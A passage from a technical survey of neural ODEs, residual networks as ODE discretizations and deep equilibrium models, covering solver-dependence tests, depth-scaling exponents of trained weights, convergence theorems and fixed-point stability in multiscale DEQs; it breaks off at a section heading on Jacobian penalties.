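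Solver error can also separate classes without trajectories visibly crossing. Ott and colleagues constructed a flow in the plane that carries points outwards along ellipses, turning faster as they go. They applied it to the four corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, so that no straight line could separate the classes. With Euler steps of about 0.003, the solver gets the rotation wrong, and the accumulated error happens to leave the two classes on opposite sides of a line. With steps of about 0.0003, the error no longer separates them. A model could therefore take hundreds of steps, with no visible crossing, and still depend on solver error for its accuracy.

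Looking for crossings is also an unreliable check because they can appear and then disappear as the steps get smaller. In another example, the paths do not cross with steps of 1, cross with steps of 1/2, and do not cross with steps of 1/32.

A model can pass the solver test without having found the right equation. In the particle task, the true field has a resting point in each valley. The trained field had none, even with 256 steps, and pushed the classes towards different regions. Many fields classify the same points correctly, and the solver test only checks that the model follows one of them.

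One could avoid the solver during training by fitting the field directly, comparing the network's velocities with the true ones. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) describes this alternative. This method requires known velocities, which are available from simulations of physical systems but not from labelled pictures.

### Adjusting the step during training

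Since the critical step differs between tasks, finding it by trial means training many models. Ott and colleagues proposed an algorithm that looks for it during a single run:

1. Start from a step size that a standard rule for ODE solvers suggests.
2. Every 50 training iterations, measure the accuracy on one batch twice, with the training solver and with a more accurate one.
3. If the two differ by more than ten percentage points, halve the step.
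4. Otherwise lengthen the step by 10%, provided that the accuracy with the longer step still agrees with that of the better solver.

The algorithm averaged 9.8 evaluations on MNIST, 21.9 on CIFAR-10, 43.3 on the particle task and 100.5 on the spheres, all within the ranges from the trial-and-error search. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of the search's best result on three tasks. On the particle task, it reached 76.5%, compared with 79.0% for the search.

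The step size repeatedly grows until the field starts to adapt to the solver, then falls, and the model recovers over the next iterations. The ten-point threshold is also loose. A CIFAR-10 model with 55% accuracy could lose almost a fifth of its correct answers and still pass, so the procedure can leave a small dependence on the solver.

The critical step has a counterpart in theory. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that for any required accuracy, there are a network and a step size such that a Runge–Kutta solver using that step, or any shorter one, stays within the allowed error. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, so training may find a different one.

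### Continuous-in-depth networks

Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020) reached a related diagnosis in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum, using one step of Euler's method, the midpoint method or RK4. At the step size used in training, the Euler model was far more accurate than Euler's method applied to the true pendulum equation. Halving the step made the Euler model less accurate, although it improved the solution of the true equation, as in the decay example above. The models trained with the midpoint method and RK4 stayed accurate, and those two solvers were interchangeable.

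They then applied the idea to image networks with ContinuousNet. An ordinary ResNet has a separate set of weights for each layer, so there is no rule for choosing the weights of an added layer. ContinuousNet instead makes the weights a function of time, so a solver can evaluate them at any moment and take any number of steps. In the simplest version, the function is constant over each of M equal intervals, and M steps of Euler's method perform exactly the same computation as a ResNet.

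On CIFAR-10, Queiruga and colleagues used three such blocks, each with 32 intervals. The table shows results for the best model they trained with RK4, using the same weights in every row.

| Solver at test time | Steps per block | Test accuracy | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RK4 (as in training) | 32 | 93.70% | 32.6 s |
| Euler | 32 | 93.55% | 8.9 s |
| RK4, another variant | 11 | 93.44% | 11.1 s |
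| RK4, another variant | 6 | 92.28% | 6.3 s |

The model stays accurate even with less accurate solvers, which is more than it needs to pass the test of Ott and colleagues. This makes it practical to follow Chen and colleagues' suggestion of training with an accurate solver and then running the model with less computation. By contrast, the error of the Euler-trained version was lowest at exactly 32 steps, rose sharply with slightly more or fewer, and became extremely large with another solver.

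Training with RK4 gave slightly lower accuracy than training with Euler's method. The average over several runs was 93.57% for RK4 and 93.84% for Euler, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 77.99% for RK4 and 78.80% for Euler. RK4 training also took longer, because each step takes four evaluations. Queiruga and colleagues shortened it by starting with one step and one interval per block and doubling both five times during training. This took 608 minutes, compared with an estimated 1,053 without the doubling and 295 for Euler's method.

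Queiruga and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained with a higher-order solver to represent a continuous system. Experiments by Ott and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, since Euler's method passed their test when its steps were short enough and RK4 failed when its steps were too long. The solver's error must be too small for the rest of the network to exploit, and a higher-order method is one way to achieve this.

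*Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues, 2022) turned the comparison of step sizes into a general convergence test for models of physical systems. Models that passed the test were better at predicting states between and beyond their training data.

### Larger networks and chaotic systems

The models of Ott and colleagues were small, and a 55% score on CIFAR-10 is far too low for a useful classifier. *MALI* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhuang and colleagues converted an 18-layer ResNet into a neural ODE, trained it with their own solver, and tested it with others. With steps of 0.1, Euler's method, a second-order method and RK4 all gave between 69.9% and 70.0% accuracy, about the same as the original ResNet's 70.1%. So a neural ODE can pass the test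 at a realistic scale. With one step of length 1, accuracy fell to 21.9% for Euler's method and 12.6% for RK4. RK4 did worse because a higher-order method is more accurate only when the steps are short enough. When Zhuang and colleagues treated the ResNet itself as an Euler solver and changed its discretization, its accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance.

In the closest recent experiment, a forecasting study called *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, Li, Harlim and colleagues (2025) fitted neural ODEs to noisy data from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves. They trained the models with the adaptive Dormand–Prince method and then ran them with four other solvers. The long-run wave statistics of a neural ODE trained in the usual way varied with the solver. Another variant diverged under Euler's method and the midpoint method.

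Their own version gave stable results across all the solvers. Its loss has an extra term that is computed without a solver. To compute it, they multiply both sides of the differential equation by a smooth bump function that is zero at both ends of a short interval, and integrate over that interval. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the noisy data to the bump function, so training can compare the learned vector field with the data directly.

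This supports the explanation that ordinary training fits the network to the solver, but it isn't a clean repeat of the test because some of the replacement solvers are less accurate than the training solver. Those solvers could fail even on a good ODE, especially in a chaotic system, where small errors grow quickly.

### Solver dependence in a DEQ

A DEQ is less prone to this problem because its target, the fixed point, doesn't depend on the solver's path. It loses accuracy at a loose tolerance because the solver stops short of the fixed point, and a tighter tolerance brings the state closer to it. In contrast, more precision makes the predictions worse in a neural ODE that fails the test of Ott and colleagues.

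A DEQ could still show that pattern if its solver regularly stopped early during training, because the final layer would learn from the unfinished states instead of the true fixed point. Implicit differentiation probably doesn't prevent this. Ott and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy on the spheres when they trained with the adjoint method, which also doesn't backpropagate through the solver's steps. The problem is at least easy to detect in a DEQ, since the difference between f(z) and z shows during training whether the solver has finished.

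Checking that the solver has converged to a fixed point can miss a dependence on the solver when the layer has several fixed points. For example, f(z) = tanh(2z) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.957. Starting from 0.1, repeated application converges to 0.957, while Broyden's method converges to 0. Both results pass the check, so the dependence shows up only when the solver is changed.

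## Do trained residual networks approach an ODE?

Ott and colleagues tested models built as ODEs. An ordinary ResNet has no solver to swap, so the evidence has to come from its weights. The best-known guarantee of an ODE limit requires corrections that shrink as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and weights that change smoothly with depth. A designer can arrange both before training starts, but gradient descent moves every weight and the loss has no term for depth, so a network could lose or acquire these properties during training.

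### Fitting exponents to trained weights

Cohen and colleagues trained the same kind of ResNet at many depths and measured how its weights changed as they added layers. In their fully connected networks, each layer has the form

h(k+1) = h(k) + δ(k) · σ(A(k)h(k) + b(k))

where σ is tanh or ReLU, A(k) is a weight matrix, b(k) is a vector, and δ(k) is a single trainable number that scales the correction. The tanh networks use one δ for all layers. In the ReLU networks each layer has its own, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, and with one positive δ no entry of the state could ever decrease.

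They assumed that δ shrinks as L^(−α) and the weights as L^(−β), and estimated both exponents from the slopes of lines on log-log plots. A neural ODE limit needs α = 1 and β = 0, so that δ provides the whole 1/L factor and the size of the weights does not depend on L.

Three measurements describe what the weights do as L grows:

- **The sum of the matrices A(k) over all layers.** Irregular differences between layers largely cancel in a sum, so what remains is the trend. If the trend has size L^(−β), the sum grows as L^(1−β), which gives β.
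- **The largest difference between neighbouring layers, multiplied by L^β.** The multiplication undoes the general shrinkage, so the result goes to zero if the rescaled weights approach a continuous function of depth.
- **The sum of the squared weights.** Independent random weights of size 1/√L have L squares of size 1/L, which add up to a constant. A bounded sum is therefore a sign of the irregularity that leads to a stochastic differential equation.

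The deepest networks, with up to 10,321 layers, were trained on a synthetic task with 1,024 training examples of ten numbers each. A system resembling a 100-layer ResNet generated the targets, so a network of this type could in principle fit them exactly. The MNIST networks had up to 942 layers and took 25 numbers as input, which two convolutional layers with random weights computed from each image. The convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had 8 to 121 residual connections, compared with 50 in a standard 152-layer ResNet.

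| Network | Fitted exponents | Weights across the layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, fully connected | α = 0.7; β = 0.3 (synthetic) or 0.2 (MNIST) | smooth | a linear ODE |
| ReLU, fully connected | 0.8 (synthetic) or 0.9 (MNIST) for δ and A together | a trend plus an irregular part | probably a stochastic differential equation |
| ReLU, convolutional | 0.1 and 0 | a few large weights | neither |

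### Smooth tanh networks with a linear limit

The tanh networks come closest to the ODE account. Although the loss had no term encouraging smoothness, the rescaled difference between neighbouring layers fell as 1/√L, and the irregular part was so small that removing it left the loss unchanged.

But δ shrinks only as L^(−0.7), and the weights shrink as well, which changes the limit. On the synthetic task the weights contain a factor of L^(−0.3), about 0.06 at 10,321 layers. Close to zero, tanh is almost a straight line: tanh(0.06) is 0.0599. If Ā and b̄ stand for the rescaled weights, the correction is nearly

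L^(−0.7) · L^(−0.3) · (Āh + b̄) = (1/L) · (Āh + b̄)

This is an Euler step for dh/dt = Ā(t)h + b̄(t). Cohen and colleagues proved that the hidden states converge to the solution of this equation whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 1, α + β = 1, the rescaled weights are continuous, and the activation function is smooth with slope 1 at zero. The limit depends on the activation function only through its slope at zero, so the equation does not contain tanh. Solving this linear equation multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a vector, which a single layer without an activation function can also do. The limit of these very deep networks is therefore much less expressive than a neural ODE whose vector field contains tanh.

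Networks of practical depth are still some way from that limit. The relative gap between tanh(u) and u is about u²/3, so with β = 0.3 it shrinks as L^(−0.6), and a network a hundred times deeper reduces it only 16-fold. The MNIST networks could reach 99% training accuracy at great depth. A linear function of 25 numbers could hardly do that, so the networks presumably still relied on the nonlinearity of tanh. The MNIST exponents also add up to 0.9, slightly outside the range the theorem covers.

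The exponents also depend on how the network was trained. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, repeated the synthetic tanh experiment with three learning rates and three batch sizes, averaging over five random starts. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 moved α from about 0.70 to 0.55 and β from about 0.25 to 0.41, while the batch size made little difference. The sum of the two exponents stayed between 0.89 and 1.02 in all nine settings, so the total correction shrank at roughly the rate an ODE needs, but the division of that shrinkage between δ and the weights varied with training. None of the nine settings came near α = 1 and β = 0.

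### The irregular part of ReLU networks

Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the sizes of δ and the weights matter only through their product. The trend in this product shrank as L^(−0.8) on the synthetic task and as L^(−0.9) on MNIST, again close to 1/L.

However, the rescaled difference between neighbouring layers grew, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.4, and the signs of the δ(k) flipped back and forth through the network. Irregular weights of size 1/√L would give exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, close to the measured values. The sum of squares also stayed bounded, as expected for such weights.

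At 10,000 layers, with the constants set to 1, the trend contributes about 0.0006 per layer and the irregular part about 0.01, roughly 16 times as much. Over the whole network, the trend adds up to about 6.3, while the irregular part mostly cancels and leaves about 1, so neither is negligible.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the irregular part matters by deleting it and keeping only the trend. On the synthetic task this raised the training loss about tenfold. Part of what the network had learned was therefore in the differences between neighbouring layers. (They call this part noise, but in a trained network it could be a precise pattern that happens to vary quickly with depth.)

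The stochastic limit is less well supported than the linear ODE. Its theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero, where the activation's inputs concentrate as the weights shrink. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating ReLU by smooth functions and taking the limit of the resulting equations, but note that this limit may be hard to establish.

### Convolutional networks with a few large weights

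The CIFAR-10 networks have a nearly standard design but leave out batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output to a standard mean and spread. Their largest weights barely shrank with depth, and the differences between neighbouring layers did not vanish. The square root of the sum of the squared weights stayed about the same between 8 and 121 connections, whereas it would have grown almost fourfold if every layer had weights of constant size. Cohen and colleagues infer that a limited number of weights stay large while the rest become negligible.

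For example, suppose that 3 of a network's L layers have weights of size 1 and the rest have weights of zero. The largest weight is 1 and the sum of squares is 3, however large L is. The state moves a fixed distance in each of the three layers and does not change in the others, so in the limit of infinite L its path has three jumps. The kinds of ordinary and stochastic differential equations considered here have continuous solutions, so they cannot describe this path.

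Cont and colleagues report test errors that are consistent with this. The error was 6.64% with 8 connections, 5.98% with both 14 and 20, and 6.37% with 121, so most of the added layers contributed little. Still, these depths span only a factor of 15, a short range for inferring a limit, whereas those in the synthetic task span a factor of more than 3,000. The networks also omitted batch normalization, so standard ResNets may behave differently.

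### The distance between a ResNet and its ODE

Sander and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They put the 1/L factor in by hand and asked how far such a network can be from an ODE that passes through its layers. The vector field of this ODE agrees with the correction of layer k at time k/L and changes smoothly in between. They proved that, at every layer, the distance between the network's state and the ODE's state is at most

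C · (e^λ − 1) / (2λL)

where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the field with respect to the state, and C is the largest acceleration, meaning the greatest rate at which the velocity changes along a path.

The formula follows from the error of one Euler step. During a step of length 1/L the velocity changes by at most about C/L, so the step adds an error of at most C/(2L²). Over L steps these errors sum to at most C/(2L), and the factor (e^λ − 1)/λ accounts for the field amplifying earlier errors over later steps.

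No smaller bound holds in general. With a velocity of 2t, the exact path covers a distance of 1 between time 0 and time 1, while ten Euler steps cover 0.9. The bound here is 2/(2 · 10) = 0.1, which equals the gap.

Depth alone may not close the gap, because C can grow with L. If the corrections of neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, the field must change by that amount within a time of 1/L, so its rate of change is proportional to L and cancels the L in the denominator. This happens with the weights that alternate between +1 and −1, where the ResNet ends at 1 and the ODE at 1/3. In another example from Sander and colleagues, layer k adds k/L to the state. The network adds (L − 1)/2 in total and the ODE adds L/2, so they differ by 1/2 at any depth, even though the field is linear in time.

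With tied or smoothly varying weights, C stays bounded and the gap shrinks as 1/L. In *A Unified Representation of Neural Networks Architectures*, Prieur, Lazar and Robu (2025) derive approximation errors for networks whose width grows with their depth, also assuming that the weights are uniformly continuous functions. Such results hold however the weights were obtained, so they leave open whether training produces weights like these.

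Training can also produce a residual network that does not approximate an ODE. Sander and colleagues trained two 300-layer ResNets, one to compute x²/2 and one to compute −x²/2. The paths of the first were smooth and did not meet, while those of the second were jagged and crossed. For positive inputs, x²/2 preserves their order and −x²/2 reverses it. No flow on a line can reverse the order of its inputs, so the second network could not fit its data while approximating an ODE.

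### Running a ResNet backwards

If a ResNet's layers are short Euler steps, it should be possible to retrace them. A computer could then train the network without storing its hidden states, as the adjoint method does for a neural ODE. Sander and colleagues recomputed each state from the one after it:

h(k) ≈ h(k+1) − (1/L) · f(h(k+1))

This is only approximate, because the forward pass evaluated the correction at h(k). For the layer h + (2/L)h, each forward step multiplies the state by 1 + 2/L and each backward step multiplies it by 1 − 2/L. Running all L layers forward and then backward therefore multiplies the starting state by (1 − 4/L²)^L. This factor is 0.84 with 23 layers, 0.96 with 100 and 0.996 with 1,000.

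The error in the recomputed states generally shrinks as 1/L if the corrections and their slopes stay below bounds that do not depend on depth, even if the weights do not vary smoothly. In the alternating example, the correction does not depend on the state, so the backward pass recovers every state exactly even though the network never approaches its ODE. Retracing therefore tests whether the steps and their slopes are small enough, but provides little evidence about whether the weights vary smoothly.

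Training broke down when Sander and colleagues tried the method on a realistic network. They trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet and used the recomputed states only in the third of its four stages, which is the longest, with 23 residual blocks. The blocks of an ordinary ResNet-101 evidently take steps too large for this method to recompute earlier states accurately.

Adding the 1/L factor doesn't by itself shorten the steps, because training can offset a factor of 1/23 by making the corrections 23 times larger. With the factor, ResNet-101 reached 77.9% on ImageNet, against 77.8% without it, and 95.5% on CIFAR-10 either way, so the factor didn't reduce accuracy, at least at this depth. The nearly identical scores are also what one would expect if training had offset the factor.

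On CIFAR-10, a simpler ResNet trained with recomputed states had a large test error when it was shallow but matched ordinary backpropagation when it was deep. Networks built on Heun's method needed fewer layers to succeed. Their reconstruction error does depend on smoothness, and it falls faster than 1/L when weights in neighbouring layers are similar.

For larger networks, Sander and colleagues began with tied weights:

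1. They trained a ResNet by ordinary backpropagation, with the same weights in every block of a stage. It had four blocks per stage for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.
2. They copied these weights into a much deeper network. On CIFAR-10 the third stage grew to 64 blocks, and on ImageNet every stage grew to 100.
3. They untied the weights and trained further, recomputing the states instead of storing them. On CIFAR-10 they trained only the enlarged stage.

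The second step resembles the solver test of Ott and colleagues, since adding copies of a tied block with the 1/L factor amounts to taking shorter Euler steps along the same field. Accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and above 72% on ImageNet, so these networks had learned something near a true flow. The last step raised accuracy from 95.25% to 95.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 75.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result beat the roughly 70% that Zhuang and colleagues' neural ODE reached, but it was 2.7 points below the ordinary ResNet-101 despite using far more blocks.

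### Why training can keep the weights smooth

After untying, each block can change independently, and the ODE account depends on whether neighbouring blocks stay similar. They can stay similar because they receive similar gradients. A layer's gradient depends on its incoming state and the sensitivity passed back from above, and with a 1/L factor both change by only about 1/L from one layer to the next.

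In a residual network whose state is a single number h and whose kth layer, out of L, computes h + (θ(k)/L)h, training changes all the weights by nearly the same amount. The output is the input times the product of all the factors 1 + θ(k)/L, so its derivative with respect to θ(k) is the output divided by L + θ(k). Layers with equal weights therefore get equal gradients, and in a 100-layer network, two layers whose weights differ by 0.1 get gradients that differ by about 0.1%.

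Sander and colleagues proved this for linear layers, which have no activation function. A network of L layers must start with small weights and a loss below a certain threshold, and the weights of neighbouring layers must start within a constant times 1/L of each other. They then stay within a larger constant times 1/L however long training lasts. As depth grows, the weights approach a continuous function of depth, and the network approaches a linear ODE at a rate of 1/L. The theorem covers only networks that multiply their input by a matrix.

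Marion and colleagues extended the result to layers with an activation function. Leaving out factors that depend on width, their layer is

h(k+1) = h(k) + (1/L) · V(k) · σ(W(k)h(k))

For a fixed amount of training, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The correction has the 1/L factor.
- All the matrices V(k) start at zero, and all the W(k) start as copies of one random matrix. Any other start will do if the weights are values of a Lipschitz function of depth.
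- The activation function is smooth and bounded.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The learning rate for the layers contains a factor of L, to make up for the 1/L in their gradients, and a clipping rule limits the size of the gradients.

Under these conditions, as L grows, the weights converge to a Lipschitz function of depth at every moment of training, and the hidden states converge to the solution of the corresponding neural ODE. This ODE keeps its activation function, unlike the limit of the tanh networks of Cohen and colleagues.

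The proof first bounds the gap between neighbouring layers. Since the gradients are clipped, no weight can travel far in a limited time. Let D be the largest gap between neighbours. Two neighbours receive different gradients partly because their weights differ, by at most D, and partly because their states differ, by about 1/L. The gap therefore grows no faster than

dD/dt = a·D + b/L

for some constants a and b that don't depend on depth. Since D starts at zero, it is at most b·t·e^(at)/L after a training time t. At any fixed time it shrinks as 1/L.

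The rest of the proof shows that the weights converge to a single function. At each depth, plotting the weights against k/L gives a staircase, and the bound on D limits how steep any of these staircases can be. By the Arzelà–Ascoli compactness theorem, some sequence of ever deeper networks then has weights that converge to a continuous function. This function follows its own differential equation during training, and by Picard's theorem that equation has only one solution. Every convergent sequence therefore has the same limit, so the weights converge to it as depth grows.

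The bound on D grows exponentially with training time, so it is useless if training never stops. To cover endless training, Marion and colleagues assume that the number of units in each layer is at least proportional to the number of training examples, that the network has a minimum depth, that the state is wide enough to hold both input and output, and that the targets are not too large. Under these assumptions, the gradient cannot become small while the loss is still large, so the loss falls exponentially and the weights stop changing before those of neighbouring layers can drift apart. The limiting ODE fits the training data perfectly.

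For tanh, the proof requires at least 290,000 units per training example. Experiments suggest that much narrower networks can also work. In one with 64 units, 64 layers and 50 random training examples, the loss went to zero over 80,000 iterations and the weights still looked like a smooth function of depth. In another, the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring layers shrank as 1/L and grew with training time much more slowly than the bound allows.

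### Tied and independent starting weights

Marion and colleagues trained 256-layer convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10, all with the 1/L factor and batch normalization. They varied the activation function and the starting weights. GELU is a smooth function that resembles ReLU. The accuracies are medians over five runs.

| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth weights after training |
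|---|---|---|---|
| none | tied | 59.8% | yes |
| none | independent | 59.6% | no |
| GELU | tied | 79.9% | yes |
| GELU | independent | 85.7% | no |
| ReLU | tied | 88.1% | no |
| ReLU | independent | 88.4% | no |

Smoothness was judged from plots of individual weights across the layers. A numerical check was consistent with the plots. The average difference between neighbouring layers was about ten times smaller in networks trained from a smooth initialization than in those trained from an independent one.

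With a smooth activation function, weights that start out tied across layers still vary smoothly with depth after they separate, while independently initialized weights remain irregular. The GELU network that stayed smooth lost almost six points of accuracy. The ReLU network lost no accuracy by starting from tied weights, but its weights did not stay smooth.

Marion and colleagues use a small example to show how the kink in ReLU can drive the weights of adjacent layers apart during training. The state h is a single positive number, and layer k maps it to h + (1/100) · ReLU(w(k)h). The network has 100 layers, whose weights initially alternate between −0.01 and +0.01, and the target is twice the input. In the layers with negative weights, ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so those weights never change. The 50 positive weights receive the same gradient and rise together to about 1.4,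 at which point the network doubles its input. Adjacent weights that started 0.02 apart end about 1.4 apart, and this final gap doesn't shrink in deeper versions of the network.

Training has destroyed the smoothness of this network's weights, but the network still approaches an ODE because its average correction remains smooth. Half of its layers do nothing and the other half multiply the state by 1 + 1.4/100, so any short stretch of layers has the same average effect. The whole network therefore behaves like dh/dt = 0.7h, whose flow multiplies the input by e^0.7, or about 2.

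The same reservation applies to the rows of the table with independent starting weights. Marion and colleagues conclude that those networks do not discretize a neural ODE, but irregular weights rule out only an ODE whose field at time k/L is the correction of layer k. The networks could still approach an ODE whose field averages over many layers, like the limit in Chizat's theorem. Checking for that would require measuring the corrections over stretches of layers instead of plotting single weights.

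### Where ordinary recipes start

Most practitioners use neither tied starting weights nor the 1/L factor. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* explains why the usual choice is different. The analysis concerns networks at the start of training, with independent random weights and a factor s in front of every correction. The expected squared change in the state, relative to its squared starting size, lies between

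(1 + s²/2)^L − 1 and (1 + s²)^L − 1

Without a scaling factor (s = 1), 50 layers change the state by a typical factor of at least 25,000. With s = 1/L, 1,000 layers change it by only 2% to 3%. With s = 1/√L, the change is about as large as the state itself at any depth. Gradients behave the same way on the backward pass. According to work that the same paper cites, batch normalization has roughly the effect of a 1/√L factor, so a network with the standard independent weights and batch normalization corresponds to a stochastic differential equation at the start of training.

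The right scaling factor depends on how similar neighbouring layers are, because similar corrections cancel less than independent ones. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* also reports experiments on intermediate cases, with starting weights drawn from a random process whose smoothness is set by a number H. At H = 1/2 the weights are independent, and as H approaches 1 they become nearly constant across layers. Between these values, the factor that kept a 1,000-layer network stable was about 1/L^H, where L is the number of layers. The neural ODE is therefore at one end of a continuous range, and a designer has to deliberately choose weights that vary smoothly across layers to reach it.

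The ReLU networks of Cohen and colleagues fit this account, since the irregular part of their weights is the size that independent weights have in the stochastic limit. That part may have come from the starting weights, with the rest of the network adapting to it during training, which would explain why deleting it did so much damage. Their tanh networks fit less easily, because they became smooth even though no theorem covers their training. They may have become smooth because the random part of the starting weights was small compared with what training added, which is nearly the same for neighbouring layers.

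Final accuracy gives little reason to prefer either end of the range. The paper that introduced the adjustable starting weights reports results for such networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data, with the learning rate tuned for each. The networks failed if the factor was much too large for the smoothness of their weights. Otherwise accuracy was roughly level, with perhaps a slight decline on CIFAR-10 as the factor became very small. After training, the weights of the 1,000-layer networks still reflected their initial smoothness.

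## Image models and the problem of keeping a fixed point solvable

A DEQ has an output only if its layer has a fixed point that the solver can find. The loss measures only prediction quality, so training can leave the layer without such a fixed point, just as it can undo the smoothness that lets a residual network approach an ODE. Image models made this problem harder to ignore because their hidden states are much larger than those of language models.

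### Four resolutions and one fixed point

Most image networks process a picture in stages, each on a coarser grid than the last. Fine grids keep the edges of objects, while coarse grids let a small convolution combine distant parts of the picture. A DEQ has only one layer, so it has no stages. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2020), in *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, kept several resolutions side by side instead. The state of their model, the MDEQ, is a set of up to four grids, and one application of its layer has two parts:

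1. A small residual block updates each grid separately. The block for the finest grid also receives the input picture.
2. A fusion step converts every updated grid to every other resolution and adds the results, so each new grid is a mixture of all of them.

The solver looks for a state in which no grid changes. All the grids start at zero, and the coarser ones learn about the picture only through the fusion step. A version with one number per grid shows how this works. Let a stand for the fine grid and b for the coarse one:

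a ← 0.4a + 0.2b + x, b ← 0.3a + 0.4b

With x = 3, the pair (a, b) moves from (0, 0) through (3, 0), (4.2, 0.9) and (4.86, 1.62) towards (6, 3), where both equations hold.

The MDEQ had to change some standard parts of image networks, including dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. Dropout normally picks new entries each time the layer is applied, so the layer would keep changing during a solve and could not have a fixed point. The MDEQ instead zeroes the same entries throughout a solve. Broyden's method also needed too much memory, since the Jacobian for high-resolution street scenes was more than 2,000 times larger than in the 2019 language model. To save memory, the solver kept only its most recent corrections.

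On ImageNet, the MDEQ roughly matched layered networks with similar numbers of weights:

| Model | Weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 75.1% |
| Small MDEQ | 18M | 75.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 52M | 77.1% |
| Large MDEQ | 63M | 77.5% |
| DenseNet-264 | 74M | 79.7% |
| Largest MDEQ | 81M | 79.2% |

A DEQ with a single resolution and 18 million weights reached 72.9%, so using several resolutions added about 2.6 points. A version of the large MDEQ that applied its layer five times, instead of solving for the fixed point, reached 75.9%, compared with 77.5% with the solver.

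The same models also labelled every pixel of the street photographs in Cityscapes. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over classes. The largest MDEQ scored 80.3, above the 78.5 of DeepLabv3, a well-known layered model, but below the 81.1 of the best model in the comparison.

The MDEQ used over 60% less training memory than ResNet-101 but ran 2.7 times slower on CIFAR-10. It is slower partly because it keeps the finest grid throughout, whereas a ResNet does most of its computation on coarse grids.

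### How training makes the equation harder

In 2021 Bai and colleagues found that as a DEQ trained on CIFAR-10, the residual left after a fixed number of solver iterations grew steadily in both the forward and backward solves. The Jacobian at the computed state grew too. The 2019 language models had also needed more solver iterations as training progressed. By the end of training, a DEQ can need more than three times as many iterations as at the start.

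Researchers usually cap the number of solver iterations, which hides the problem. The solver then returns a state that isn't a fixed point, and the implicit gradient becomes noisy. Language DEQs trained with fewer than 20 function evaluations often diverged.

Small changes to the layer could also break training. Moving the normalization step away from the end of a transformer layer made the model diverge after about 25,000 training steps, and removing weight normalization made it diverge after about 18,000. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and might be expected to help, often made training less stable.

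### What gradient descent preserves

A linear DEQ is simple enough to show which properties training keeps. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, study layers of this kind, the smallest being

y = θ₁x + θ₂y

Its fixed point is θ₁x/(1 − θ₂). Multiplying θ₁ and 1 − θ₂ by the same number changes neither the output nor the loss, so the loss is constant along every straight line through the point θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1. The gradient is perpendicular to these lines, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps therefore moves the weights along a circle around that point:

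θ₁² + (1 − θ₂)² = constant

Training can't reach the centre of the circle, where the layer reads y = y and every y is a solution. The circle also crosses the line θ₂ = 1, where the layer has no fixed point if θ₁x is nonzero. But the output and the loss grow without limit near those crossings, and gradient descent only lowers the loss, so training never reaches them and the fixed point exists throughout. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove this for layers with matrices in place of θ₁ and θ₂, and for ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps.

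Repeating the layer may nevertheless stop converging. Suppose the target is y = x and training starts from θ₁ = √8 and θ₂ = 0. At first the layer's output does not depend on its state, so one application reaches the fixed point. Training stays on the circle, which here has radius 3, and the correct answer requires θ₁ = 1 − θ₂, so training ends at θ₁ ≈ 2.12 and θ₂ ≈ −1.12. Each application of the trained layer multiplies the error by −1.12, so repeating the layer diverges. The fixed point is still exactly right, and Broyden's method would find it in two steps.

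For nonlinear layers, the proof covers a single unit, y = σ(θ₁·x + θ₂y), with a smoothly rising activation function such as the sigmoid. If the weights start close enough to the target weights, they move closer to them throughout training. They therefore stay in a region where the layer is always a contraction. Dandapanthula and Ramdas assume exact forward solves and a target that the unit can represent. Image models have neither, so the result provides little evidence about them.

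The way a program approximates the implicit gradient also matters. A common shortcut keeps only the first few terms of the sum I + J + J² + …, where J is the layer's Jacobian. In the linear example, keeping one term multiplies the exact gradient by 1 − θ₂, and keeping two multiplies it by 1 − θ₂². The two-term gradient is zero at θ₂ = −1, so training from the same starting point stops there, with an output of 1.118x. Training with the one-term gradient continues past this point and learns y = x.

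On CIFAR-10, the choice of gradient affected whether the fixed point stayed solvable. Dandapanthula and Ramdas trained a small multiscale DEQ with at most 22 solver iterations and measured the gap between f(z) and z, relative to the size of f(z), in the worst batch of each epoch:

| Gradient | Test accuracy | Relative gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One term | 81.6% | 0.016 |
| Two terms | 83.0% | 0.036 |
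| Three terms | 60.0% | 0.93 |
| Backpropagation through five extra damped iterations | 85.3% | 0.12 |

With three terms, applying the layer to the supposed fixed point changed it by almost its whole size. The most accurate model also left a larger gap than two of the others. These are single runs with untuned settings, but they fit the broader pattern that good predictions don't require an accurate fixed point. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to keep the fixed point accurate.

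### Penalizing the Jacobian

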